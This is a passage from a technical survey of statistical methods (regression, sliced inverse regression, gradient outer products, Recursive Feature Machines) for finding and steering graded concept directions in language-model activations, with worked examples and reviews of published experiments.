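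Suppose the score follows a single-index model, y = g(β·h, e), where the link g is unknown and e is noise independent of h. Let u = β·h be the index, and center h so that its mean is zero. The linearity condition requires E[h | u], the average activation among examples with the same index, to be a linear function of u. The theorem is then

Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y) = κβ, with κ = Cov(u, y)/Var(u)

The proof takes a few lines. By the linearity condition, E[h | u] = au for some vector a. Multiplying both sides by u and averaging gives Σβ = a Var(u), so a = Σβ/Var(u). For a fixed u, the score depends only on the noise, so h and y are independent given u. Therefore

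Cov(h, y) = E[ E[h | u] E[y | u] ] = a Cov(u, y) = κΣβ

and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves κβ.

The statistician David Brillinger proved the result in 1982 for normally distributed inputs and squared error. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extended it to any loss L(θ, y) that is convex in the prediction θ = a + b·h, provided the expected loss has a proper minimum. Because the loss is convex, replacing b·h by its average given u can't raise the expected loss. Under the linearity condition, that average is a multiple of β·h, so for any b, some multiple of β does at least as well.

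Logistic regression meets the convexity requirement, even with fractional labels. Beta regression on the log-odds scale does not meet it for all scores, so Li and Duan's conditions don't cover it directly. The linearity condition holds for normal distributions and other distributions with elliptical contours, but whether activations satisfy it is an empirical question.

The scale factor κ is the slope of the best straight-line fit of the score on the index. If κ is zero, least squares cannot recover the direction, however much data there is. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example y = u² + e in *A Consistent and Scalable Algorithm for Best Subset Selection*. Entropy behaves similarly when a model chooses between two answers, A and B. It peaks when they are equally likely and falls as either becomes more likely. If the index measures the preference for A over B and is distributed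 symmetrically around zero across prompts, κ is zero even though the index completely determines the entropy. Averaging fails too, because Cov(h, y) = κΣβ is zero.

Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016) show in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* that this problem doesn't arise when the link is nondecreasing and not constant, because κ is then nonzero. A judge who compresses the scale therefore changes only the length of the estimate, as with averaging.

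Tang and colleagues replace each score with its rank. The regression still recovers β under the same linearity condition, again as long as the scale factor isn't zero. Ranks don't change when a judge stretches or compresses the scale, so they suit labels whose order is more reliable than their spacing.

*The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) proves that, under the linearity condition, some estimator of β that doesn't know the link is as efficient in large samples as the best one that uses the true link. But the samples must be large. For normally distributed inputs, Balabdaoui and colleagues give the error of least squares as order √(d/n), the same rate as for a straight-line link. Ignoring constants, the error is 1.9 for 1,000 prompts and 3,584 dimensions, which is larger than the length of β, a unit vector. Reducing the activations to 50 principal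 components would lower the error to 0.22.

*Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need the linearity condition. The average of −y∇log p(h), where p is the probability density of the activations, equals β times the average slope of the link. For normally distributed activations, this reduces to least squares, so κ is the average slope. For any other distribution, the researcher has to know p, which isn't realistic for activations with thousands of dimensions.

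The theorem also shows when regression and averaging disagree. Because Cov(h, y) = κΣβ, averaging recovers β only if Σβ points along β. The argument for averaging instead assumed that a concept adds a vector v to the activation, in which case Cov(h, y) recovers v. Both descriptions can fit the same data, as in the example with harmfulness and length, where β is (1, −1) and v is (1, 0).

The single-index model is most natural for labels that the network computes from its activations. For a fixed pair of tokens, the difference in log-probability is exactly linear in the final normalized activation, so β is a direction the network uses. A prompt's harmfulness, by contrast, is a property of the text before the model processes it, so the description with v suits it better.

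### Birth years, populations and other numbers

Early work on graded properties in language models used facts with numerical answers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) applied partial least squares to six properties, including birth year, population and elevation. For each property, they asked Llama-2-13B about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network. They used the model's own answer as the label.

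Seven components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91, where R² is the share of the label's variance that the prediction explains. R² was at least 0.79 for the other properties, except elevation, where it was 0.43. Across the models tested, two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best R². Regression on principal components, which ignore the label, needed far more dimensions.

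Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of a single component to the activations of 100 held-out people or places for each property. They measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer. This correlation is 1 if the answer always rises with the edit. It was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population, and 0.88 for elevation. Elevation had the worst fit, so a consistent effect didn't require a good prediction.

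The component with the largest covariance wasn't always the best one to steer with. When the model answered a question about Karl Popper's birth year, the first component had a rank correlation of 0.91 and the fifth 0.98. The edits also affected other properties. Some of this is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two averages were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53.

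*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka et al., 2024) tested whether models use such directions to compare two people or places. Five components predicted birth year, death year and latitude in Llama-3-8B with an R² above 0.8. Adding the first component at the second name changed yes-or-no answers about birth and death years much more often than adding a random direction did. The effect was weak for latitude, where the model's original answers were close to chance. The measure counted any changed answer, so it doesn't show whether the answers changed as expected.

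In a 2025 follow-up, *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues fitted one or two components to about 1,000 examples of each property and report a lower R² for population than for birth year in both models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was also lower for population (0.63) than for birth year (0.84). In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was higher for population (0.62) than for birth year (0.03), which the researchers attribute to poorly structured representations of early birth years.

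They suggest that population figures are harder to encode because they change over time and texts often round them. The label's scale may also contribute. Populations span several orders of magnitude, so if the label is the raw count, a few very large places dominate the squared error. Regressing on the logarithm or rank would test this explanation.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also found that partial least squares can hide how a model spaces numbers. They gave models numbers near successive powers of ten. Along the first principal component of Llama-2-7B, each gap between successive powers was 0.83 times the previous one, which is tighter than logarithmic spacing. Along the partial least squares direction, the gaps grew by a factor of 2.6, because the fit stretches the scale to match the raw numbers. A high R² therefore shows that a score is easy to read from the activations, but not that the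 model spaces its values evenly.

### Editing verb bias to a chosen value

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, used regression to set a graded property, verb bias, to specific values. English speakers can say "give the child the ball" or "give the ball to the child", and verbs differ in how strongly they prefer one form or the other. This preference is called verb bias. People and language models also tend to repeat a form they have just encountered, an effect called priming.

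The dataset contained 22 verbs and 23,100 sentences. Zhou and colleagues tested three Llama models and reported the results for Llama-2-13B, as the others behaved similarly. They gave the model sequences of sentences that all used the same verb in the same form, and recorded the activation at the verb in the last sentence. Each steering vector was the average activation over ten such sequences. They computed 50 vectors for each combination of verb and form, or 2,200 in total.

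They added these vectors at the verb of new sentences with no preceding examples. They then measured the probability of the "to" version as a share of the total probability of both versions. From layer 15 onward, vectors from "to" sentences raised this share for every verb, and vectors from the other form lowered it. At layer 10, the effect was unreliable.

The label for each steering vector was its verb's bias, a number between 0 and 1 equal to the model's average preference for the "to" form without any priming. Zhou and colleagues reduced the 5,120-dimensional vectors to 50 principal components, scaled each component to unit variance, and fitted a beta regression. If z is a vector in these coordinates, η is its current prediction on the link's scale and η* is the target, the smallest edit that reaches the target is

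Δz = (η* − η)w / ‖w‖²

They applied the edit only to the five components with the largest weights, then converted the result back to an activation. Editing only the top component, or all 50, made no significant difference.

The experiment compared four conditions:

| Condition | Verb bias after the edit | Relation between the verb's original bias and the preference for "to" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original value b | Rising |
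| Flipped | 1 − b | Falling |
| Fully biased toward "to" | 1 | Nearly flat |
| Fully biased toward the other form | 0 | Nearly flat |

Without an edit, vectors from verbs that favor "to" pushed new sentences further toward "to". Flipping the verbs' bias reversed this effect, and giving all verbs the same bias almost removed it. Vectors from "to" sentences still produced a stronger preference for "to" than vectors from the other form, so the edit changed the verb's effect without erasing the form of the example sentences.

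The 2,200 vectors have only 22 distinct labels, so a regression could learn to recognize the verbs. To check this, Zhou and colleagues fitted the regression on 21 verbs and predicted the bias of the one they left out. The rank correlation between predicted and actual bias was weak up to layer 7, rose to about 0.8 around layer 10 and was stable after layer 23. So the direction generalizes to new verbs in the middle and later layers. But the edits had an effect as early as layer 5, where prediction for new verbs was poor, so the early edits may depend partly on features of individual verbs.

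Zhou and colleagues also edited a second variable, the difference between a verb's bias and the form that the example sentences actually used. It can be negative, so they fitted it with ordinary least squares. It measures how surprising the examples were, and in earlier work more surprising examples produced stronger priming. The unedited steering vectors did not reproduce this pattern, but from layer 15 onward, editing the variable shifted preferences in the way expected of a surprise-driven process. They interpret this result cautiously, because the variable partly reflects which form the examples used.

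The study shows that a regression direction can control a graded property predictably, but it doesn't compare regression with a difference of means, so it doesn't show that regression does this better than averaging.

### What a chosen value adds to a two-group contrast

A two-group contrast gives a vector v, and steering adds the same multiple of v to every activation. Suppose two prompts have predicted harmfulness scores of 0.3 and 0.9. A vector that raises the first to 0.7 raises the second to 1.3, which is off the scale. With a linear regression, the researcher can set both to a target y* instead:

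h′ = h + (y* − ŷ(h))a, where w·a = 1

Here ŷ(h) is the predicted score and a is the direction of the edit. For a target of 0.7, one prompt's score rises by 0.4 and the other's falls by 0.2.

Graded labels allow more demanding tests. From a contrast between verbs that favor "to" and verbs that don't, one could predict only that adding v increases the use of "to". Many vectors could pass that test, including one that increases it for an unrelated reason. Zhou and colleagues instead predicted that the relation across 22 verbs would reverse in one condition and flatten in two others. A vector that pushes every sentence toward "to" by the same amount would not change this relation.

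Edits along the covariance direction can also set an activation's score to a chosen value y*. EleutherAI's erasure formula moves each activation to the average score, and replacing that average with y* would move it to y* instead. But the formula requires the true label of every example. A regression estimates the score from the activation, so it also works on new text without labels.

Many directions a satisfy w·a = 1, and the choice among them depends on how the researcher measures the size of an edit. The shortest edit points along w. In the example with harmfulness and length, this edit raises the predicted harmfulness by 1 by adding (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers the length r by 0.5. If the researcher instead measures size relative to how much the activations normally vary in that direction, the smallest edit points along Σw, which for least squares is Cov(h, y). In the example, this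 edit adds (1, 0) and doesn't change the length.

Zhou and colleagues in effect made the second choice by scaling the principal components to unit variance. With least squares and all 50 components, their formula would use the regression direction to read the score and the covariance direction to edit it, within the space of those components. They used beta regression, which does this only approximately. A researcher can therefore use regression to read the score and still move the activations along the vector that averaging would give.

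A researcher can edit an activation so that the regression predicts a chosen value, but the model's behavior may not change in proportion. When Heinzerling and Inui edited a model's representation of the population of Zittau, a German town, the smallest step upward changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million. To produce a particular answer, a researcher would have to try several target values and record the model's response to each.

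## The case for estimating a subspace

Averaging and regression both return one vector. That is enough when the score depends on the activation through a single projection, but some scores depend on several. A StrongREJECT score is zero if the model refuses, and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the answer is. If the model represents refusal and answer quality in different directions, a single vector has to mix them or leave one out. Subspace methods estimate all the relevant directions together. Some of them also work for labels like entropy, where averaging and regression can fail completely.

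### The central subspace and the central mean subspace

The theory comes from sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics. Let P be the projection onto a subspace of activation space. The subspace is sufficient for the score y if the activation h and y are independent given Ph, so that once Ph is known, the rest of h doesn't help predict y. The whole activation space is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest subspace that is. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, define the central subspace as the intersection of all sufficient subspaces and note that it exists under weak conditions. In a single-index model, the central subspace is the line along β.

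The central mean subspace is the smallest subspace for which the average score, E[y | h], depends on h only through Ph. It lies inside the central subspace, because a projection that preserves the whole distribution of y also preserves its mean.

Suppose a judge's harmfulness scores are right on average but noisier for long responses. Length doesn't change the average score, so the central mean subspace contains only the harmfulness direction. The central subspace also contains the length direction, because length predicts how noisy the scores are.

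*RECAP* (Tang and Allen, 2026), which presents a method for calibrating statistical tests by simulation, includes an example where the two subspaces differ even more. The test statistic is the sum of (Yⱼ − μⱼ)²/μⱼ over m observed counts Yⱼ, where μⱼ is the mean that a Poisson model predicts for Yⱼ. Each term averages 1, so the statistic averages m whatever the model's parameters are, and the central mean subspace contains only the zero vector. But the variance of each term is 2 + 1/μⱼ, which changes with the parameters, so the central subspace contains directions that can't be found by predicting the average. Tang and Allen need those directions because their tests depend on the upper tail of the statistic's distribution.

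The central mean subspace is usually the better target for steering. In the judge example, moving activations along the length direction would make the scores more variable without raising them. The central subspace is more useful for erasure if the goal is to remove everything that predicts the score.

### Sliced inverse regression

Predicting y from thousands of activation coordinates is hard, but averaging the activations at each level of y is easy. In 1991 the statistician Ker-Chau Li turned this observation into an algorithm called sliced inverse regression:

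1. Whiten the activations by replacing each h with z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), which has mean zero and a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Sort the examples by score and cut them into H slices. Let pₛ be the share of examples in slice s.
3. Average z within each slice to get mₛ.
4. Compute V = p₁m₁m₁ᵀ + … + p_H m_H m_Hᵀ and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Multiply each eigenvector by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original coordinates.

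The algorithm relies on the linearity condition, as least squares does when the link is unknown. Let P now be the projection onto the central subspace in whitened coordinates. For whitened data, this condition means that E[z | Pz] = Pz. Since z and y are independent given Pz, it follows that E[z | y] = E[Pz | y] = P E[z | y]. Each slice average equals its projection, so it lies in the subspace, and so do the eigenvectors of V with nonzero eigenvalues.

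With two slices, the algorithm returns the direction that least squares gives for a 0/1 label. Let p be the share of examples in the upper slice and δ = m₁ − m₀ the difference between the slice averages. Because z has mean zero, pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀ = 0, and V simplifies to p(1 − p)δδᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is δ = Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₀), the whitened difference of means. Step 5 turns this into Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the least-squares direction.

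The weighted slice averages always sum to zero, so H slices give at most H − 1 directions. A single pass of the StrongREJECT judge can produce only nine different scores, so it gives at most eight directions.

Without whitening, the main axes of the slice averages lie in the span of the patterns Σβⱼ, where the directions βⱼ span the central subspace. The choice between averaging and regression therefore applies to subspaces as well as to single directions.

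A simplified version of StrongREJECT shows what the extra slices add. Suppose two activation coordinates, independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, represent compliance and answer quality. If compliance is negative, the model refuses and the score is 0. Otherwise the score is the answer's quality percentile, from 0 to 1. Three slices have the following averages:

| Slice | Share of examples | Average compliance | Average quality |
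|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 (refusals) | 50% | −0.80 | 0 |
| Score from 0 to 0.5 | 25% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Score above 0.5 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three averages form a triangle, so sliced inverse regression finds both directions, with eigenvalues of 0.64 for compliance and 0.32 for quality. A median split puts the refusals in one group and everything else in the other, so the difference of means is (1.6, 0), which has no quality component. Least squares gives (0.20, 0.14), a mixture of the two directions. In general, cutting a score into slices can remove directions from its central subspace but never adds any (Ghojogh et al.).

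Sampling noise makes all H − 1 eigenvalues positive, so the researcher has to decide how many directions to keep. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues is one sign of where to stop. Tang and Allen, who use a different estimator, fit subspaces of several sizes and keep the one that performs best on separate simulations.

### Entropy when the logit is symmetric

In the following toy model, the label makes every method that relies on averages fail. A language model chooses answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and answer B otherwise, where u = β·h is the logit. The label y is the entropy of this choice. Four kinds of prompt are equally common, and the rest of the activation is independent of u.

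| Logit u | Probability of A | Entropy | Slope of entropy in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 | −0.14 |

The high-entropy prompts have logits of −1 and 1, and the low-entropy prompts have logits of −3 and 3, so both groups average to zero. Because the two groups have the same mean activation, neither the difference of means nor least squares gives a direction. Sliced inverse regression fails for the same reason, and adding slices doesn't help, because u and −u always have the same entropy and cancel within a slice.

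On a finite sample, all three methods would still return a vector, but it would be entirely sampling noise. Only a test on new prompts would show this.

The variance of the logits does differ between the groups. It is 9 among the low-entropy prompts and 1 among the high-entropy prompts, compared with 5 overall. After whitening, the group variances become 1.8 and 0.2, while every direction unrelated to the logit has a variance of 1 in both groups. Sliced average variance estimation, which Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg introduced in 1991, detects such differences. It computes the covariance matrix Vₛ of z within each slice, averages (I − Vₛ)² over the slices, and takes the top eigenvectors. In the toy model, the average is 0.64 along β and zero in every unrelated direction, so the method finds β.

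Principal Hessian directions, another method by Li, looks for curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected score with respect to the activation, and its main eigenvectors are the directions along which the score bends most. If the activations are normally distributed, an identity called Stein's lemma gives the average Hessian without any differentiation:

Σ⁻¹ E[(y − ȳ)(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

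In the toy model, the average of (y − ȳ)u² is −0.78, so β again stands out from the other directions. The value is negative because entropy falls on both sides of its peak, so the researcher has to rank the eigenvalues by absolute value. Unlike least squares, this method misses a score that is linear in the activation, because such a score has no curvature.

In *Stein-Encoder*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend these identities to moments of any order while adjusting for other variables. Using data on about 1,900 breast cancer patients, they compressed each patient's 400 gene measurements into a single number. This lowered the squared error in predicting tumor size from 140.5, for a standard neural network, to 126.2.

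The AGOP finds β too. The gradient of the entropy with respect to h is β times the entropy's slope in u. The four slopes in the table average to zero, but the outer product of a gradient with itself contains the square of the slope, which is always positive. The AGOP is therefore about 0.029ββᵀ, and its top eigenvector is β.

Second-moment methods make stronger demands on the data. Sliced average variance estimation requires the linearity condition and also that the variance of z given Pz be constant, which Ghojogh and colleagues equate with a normal distribution. It must also estimate a covariance matrix in every slice, and 100 prompts per slice are very few for a matrix with 6.4 million distinct entries. However, it can recover the whole central subspace, while sliced inverse regression and principal Hessian directions may find only part of it.

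Real logits are unlikely to be exactly symmetric. If a model favors A more often than B, the cancellation is incomplete and regression has some signal, though perhaps a weak one. A researcher with access to the logits can also avoid the problem by using u itself as the label.

Adding β to the activations moves every prompt toward A. This raises entropy where B was more likely and lowers it where A was already more likely, so adding β doesn't consistently raise uncertainty. To raise entropy on every prompt, the researcher would have to set the component along β to zero, which is erasure rather than ordinary steering. Even when a direction does have a high and a low end, the researcher has to check which is which, because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary.

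### Fitting a predictor and taking its gradients

The AGOP works for a simple reason. Suppose the expected score is f(h) = g(Uh), where the r rows of U are orthonormal and span the relevant subspace. By the chain rule, ∇f(h) = Uᵀ∇g(Uh), so every gradient lies in the subspace. The AGOP is then

E[∇f ∇fᵀ] = Uᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] U

and its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the whole subspace, provided that g really varies in all r directions. This argument needs no linearity condition. But f is the expected score, so its gradients can reveal only the central mean subspace. If the noise in the score is independent of the activation, that is also the central subspace.

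The function f is unknown, so the researcher has to fit it first. A common choice is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score from the scores of similar examples. A kernel K(h, h′) measures the similarity of two activations, and the prediction is f(h) = α₁K(h, h₁) + … + αₙK(h, hₙ). The weights α solve (K + λI)α = y, where K is now the n × n matrix of similarities between training examples and λ is a ridge penalty. The prediction is a smooth function of h, so its gradient has an exact formula.

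In thousands of dimensions, ordinary similarity is a poor guide. Two prompts may be equally harmful and still lie far apart because they differ in topic, length and style. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which learn how to measure distance as they learn to predict:

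1. Set the matrix M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit a kernel predictor of the score, using the distance √((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) between activations.
3. Compute the predictor's gradient at every training example.
4. Replace M with the average outer product of these gradients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then take the top eigenvectors of M as the concept directions.

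M gives a small weight to directions along which the predictor barely changes and a larger weight to directions with large gradients. In the next round, examples that differ mainly along a low-weight direction count as close neighbors, so the score of one can help predict the score of another.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues got the idea from trained neural networks, where they found that WᵀW, with W a layer's weight matrix, closely resembles the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On the same datasets, RFMs classified 85.4% of examples correctly on average, compared with 83.8% for the same type of kernel without a learned M and 79.4% for ordinary neural networks.

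In one of their experiments, they trained an RFM on 553 photographs of airplanes and trucks, each marked with a small star whose color indicated the class. Training accuracy was 100% from the first round. Over later rounds, test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as M concentrated on the star's pixels. The RFM had found the most predictive feature from a few hundred images with thousands of pixels each, but that feature had nothing to do with airplanes or trucks. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset shared a template, an RFM could concentrate on the template in the same way.

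*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version that predicts several labels at once with a linear function. With unlimited data and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the first update of M identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights within it. Repeating the procedure then amounts to adding a penalty that favors predictors with few directions. With n examples, the error in M stays of order √(d/n) in every round, even though each round uses the same data. Least squares has the same rate, so the linear version has no advantage in how its error depends on sample size.

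### Finding the subspace before the predictor is accurate

A nonlinear function of thousands of variables can take an enormous number of examples to learn. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove that a predictor's gradients can be accurate enough to find the subspace long before its predictions are good.

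Their theorem covers scores of the form y = g(Uh) + noise, where g is a polynomial and the noise is independent of the input. Each of the d input coordinates is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The researcher fits one round of kernel ridge regression to n = d^(p+δ) examples, where p is a whole number and δ lies between 0 and 1, and then computes the AGOP. As d grows, with the number of directions r and the degree of g fixed, the top r eigenvectors converge to the central subspace if three conditions hold:

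- The part of g with degree p or lower varies in all r directions, by an amount that doesn't shrink as d grows.
- No single coordinate carries too much of the subspace. The measure of this, called coherence, runs from 1 for a subspace spread evenly over the coordinates to d/r for one that contains a coordinate axis. It has to grow more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4).
- The kernel depends on the inner product of two inputs and is sufficiently smooth, as polynomial, exponential and Gaussian kernels are on these inputs.

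The first condition explains why the subspace can be estimated before the score can be predicted accurately. With d^(p+δ) examples, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the score with degree p or lower and almost nothing of the rest. If the full polynomial has a higher degree p*, accurate prediction takes about d^(p*) examples, so the error stays large. But under the first condition, the gradients of the low-degree part already span the relevant subspace.

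Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a single-index score, where u is the projection onto the hidden direction:

g(u) = u + (u⁴ − 6u² + 3)/√24

For normally distributed inputs, the linear and quartic terms each contribute half of the variance. The linear term alone identifies the direction, so p = 1. With d = 100 and δ = 0.5, this takes 1,000 examples. Learning the quartic term with the same kernel would take about 100⁴, or 100 million. At 1,000 examples, the theory predicts a nearly correct direction and a predictor that fails to explain about half of the variance. The researcher can then project the data onto the direction and fit the curve in one dimension, which takes far fewer examples.

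Their experiments with d = 100, averaged over ten trials, support this. They used this score and one that depends on two directions. As the sample grew, the angle between the true and estimated subspaces became small while the prediction error was still fairly large. Further RFM rounds then reduced both. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first update stretches the input along the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged, which should make the next fit easier. They conjecture that the second fit can then learn higher-degree parts of the score.

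Applied literally to activations with d = 3,584, the theorem requires more than 3,584 examples even for p = 1, and most studies of concept directions use fewer. In the toy model, entropy takes the same value at u and −u, so it has no linear part and the lowest useful degree is 2, which would require more than 3,584², or about 12.8 million, examples. Reducing the activations to 50 principal components first would lower that threshold to 2,500. These figures are only a rough guide, because entropy is not a polynomial and activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

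### How RFMs compare with simpler methods

Beaglehole and colleagues tested RFMs on activations from three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. Their detection benchmarks included AgentHarm (harmful requests to AI agents), ToxicChat (user messages to a chatbot) and TruthGen (truthful and untruthful answers). The table gives F1 scores on these three benchmarks for the best single layer, averaged over the three models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

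| Method | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Principal components | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

RFMs, which are nonlinear, did better than linear regression on AgentHarm for all three models, though most of the advantage came from the 70-billion-parameter model (0.85 against 0.67). On ToxicChat, the much simpler linear regression did better for all three. On TruthGen, the two methods were practically tied.

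For steering, Beaglehole and colleagues added the top eigenvector of M at each layer. They collected 300 programming problems for training and testing, and steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFMs scored highest overall, followed by linear and logistic regression, then the difference of means and principal components. Principal components produced no valid translations. To check the ratings, Beaglehole and colleagues ran 15 programs that had received a 5, and 14 worked. When they steered models to translate English into Chinese, German or Spanish, all the methods received similar ratings.

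They also steered Llama-3.1-8B to interpret the name Newton as either the physicist Isaac Newton or the football player Cam Newton. With the RFM vector for Cam Newton, the model answered a question about Newton's birthplace with "Atlanta, Georgia". With the linear regression vector, it described a mixture of the two men and credited Newton with inventing baseball. These individual examples don't show how often either method succeeds.

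The programming result conflicts with AxBench, where the difference of means steered more than twice as well as a linear probe. AxBench covered 500 concepts and the programming test covered one, so the programming result is better evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the task than that regression is generally better for steering.

The comparison also provides little evidence about subspaces. Beaglehole and colleagues steered with only one eigenvector per layer, so they tested whether a nonlinear predictor gives a better single vector. They present learning from graded labels as an advantage of RFMs over methods that need two classes, but linear regression and the covariance direction can use graded labels too. They didn't compare their sentiment vector with vectors from other methods trained on the same review ratings.

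### When the model computes the label

The researcher doesn't have to fit a predictor for labels such as next-token entropy and the log-probability margin, because the model's later layers already compute them from the activations. Backpropagation through those layers gives the exact gradient of the label for each prompt. Radhakrishnan and colleagues define the AGOP for this case too, by treating the layers above an activation as a function of that activation.

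This removes the most demanding part of the estimate. In the toy model of entropy, the gradient for a single prompt is a multiple of β unless the logit is zero. In real networks, the gradient changes from prompt to prompt, so the researcher still has to average over many prompts. But the number needed now depends on how much the gradients vary, rather than on how hard it is to predict the label from thousands of coordinates.

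Stated confidence has no gradient when the model gives it as a number in sampled text. The researcher can instead use the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which does have a gradient. Success rates over whole sampled answers and scores from an outside judge still require a fitted predictor.

A fitted predictor's gradients show which directions carry information about the label, while the model's own gradients show which directions change the label when the activation moves along them. If a direction tracks entropy but the later layers don't use it, a predictor may rely on it heavily even though the model's gradient along it is zero. Conversely, the model may be very sensitive to a direction along which activations hardly vary. The gradient at one token position also leaves out the influence of earlier positions, which reaches the output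 through attention.

Another drawback of entropy as a target for direct gradients is that it is nearly flat when the model is almost certain. In the toy model, its slope at a logit of 10 is about 430 times smaller than at a logit of 1, and the AGOP squares that ratio. Since most tokens have an entropy close to zero, the few on which the model is uncertain would determine almost the entire matrix. The margin avoids this because its slope in the logit has the same size however certain the model is.

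## Does the best direction for reading a concept also change behavior?

Averaging and regression give different vectors even with unlimited data, because regression estimates a filter and averaging estimates a pattern. Which vector steers behavior better depends on how later layers use the activation, so only experiments that change the activation can show which one does.

### Filter and pattern

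Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in 2014 for recordings of brain activity, and Fel and colleagues apply the distinction to neural networks. The filter is the weight vector of a backward model, which estimates the concept from the activations. The pattern consists of the coefficients of a forward model, which predicts the activations from the concept.

Every filter w has a pattern. If the reading is s = w·h, regressing each activation coordinate on s gives the slopes

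Cov(h, s) / Var(s) = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

so the pattern points along Σw. The least-squares filter is w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), and multiplying it by Σ gives Cov(h, y). The covariance direction is therefore the pattern of the regression direction, and for a 0/1 label it is the difference of means. With a ridge penalty, Σw equals Cov(h, y) − λw, so a researcher who wants the pattern should compute Cov(h, y) directly rather than convert a ridge probe's weights.

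The filter and the pattern point the same way only if Cov(h, y) is an eigenvector of Σ. This is always true if activations vary equally in all directions, but activations in language models don't. The angle between the two vectors also depends on the scale of the coordinates, because multiplying one activation coordinate by 10 makes the pattern's entry for it ten times larger and the filter's entry ten times smaller.

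*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the general form of this rule to transfer directions between language models, with linear maps that predict each model's activations from the other's. A steering vector goes through the forward map, from source to target, while a filter goes through the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred filters kept 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own filter. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the filters kept in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages measure different things, and the maps may cause some of the loss.

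### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The label y equals h₁. Regression gives the direction (1, 0), because h₂ adds nothing once h₁ is known. The covariance direction is (1, 0.8), because h₂ also rises with the label. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.64, or 0.78, so they are 39 degrees apart.

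The table compares these directions with the first principal component on R², which measures how well the reading predicts the label, and V, the variance of the reading. Continuum regression trades off these two quantities.

| Direction | γ in continuum regression | R² | V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covariance, (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
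| First principal component, (1, 1) | ∞ | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

The last column shows why the covariance direction corresponds to γ = 1. For a unit vector, R² × V is proportional to the squared covariance between the reading and the label, which is largest along Cov(h, y). Fel and colleagues prove this for two groups, and the same algebra holds for graded labels. Here the covariance direction loses 8% of R² and gains 78% in variance. Regression does not account for variance, so in thousands of dimensions its filter can lie mostly along directions in which the activations vary little.

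At least two causal accounts fit the numbers in this example. In one, the later layers compute the behavior from h₁ alone, and h₂ is correlated with h₁ only because both depend on something else, such as the topic. In this case the filter is the right vector to add, because a unit vector along it raises the behavior by 1, while a unit vector along the covariance direction raises it by 0.78. The covariance direction also changes h₂, which can only cause side effects.

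In the other account, the concept is a property c of the text, and the early layers write it into both coordinates, so that h₁ = c and h₂ = 0.8c plus independent noise with a variance of 0.36. The variances, the correlation and the label are the same as before, and regression still gives the filter (1, 0). But one more unit of the concept in the text now changes the activation by (1, 0.8) on average, so adding the covariance direction reproduces that average change. If the later layers use the sum h₁ + h₂, adding a unit vector along the covariance direction raises the sum by 1.41, and adding one along the filter raises it by 1. If they use only h₂, adding the filter has no effect.

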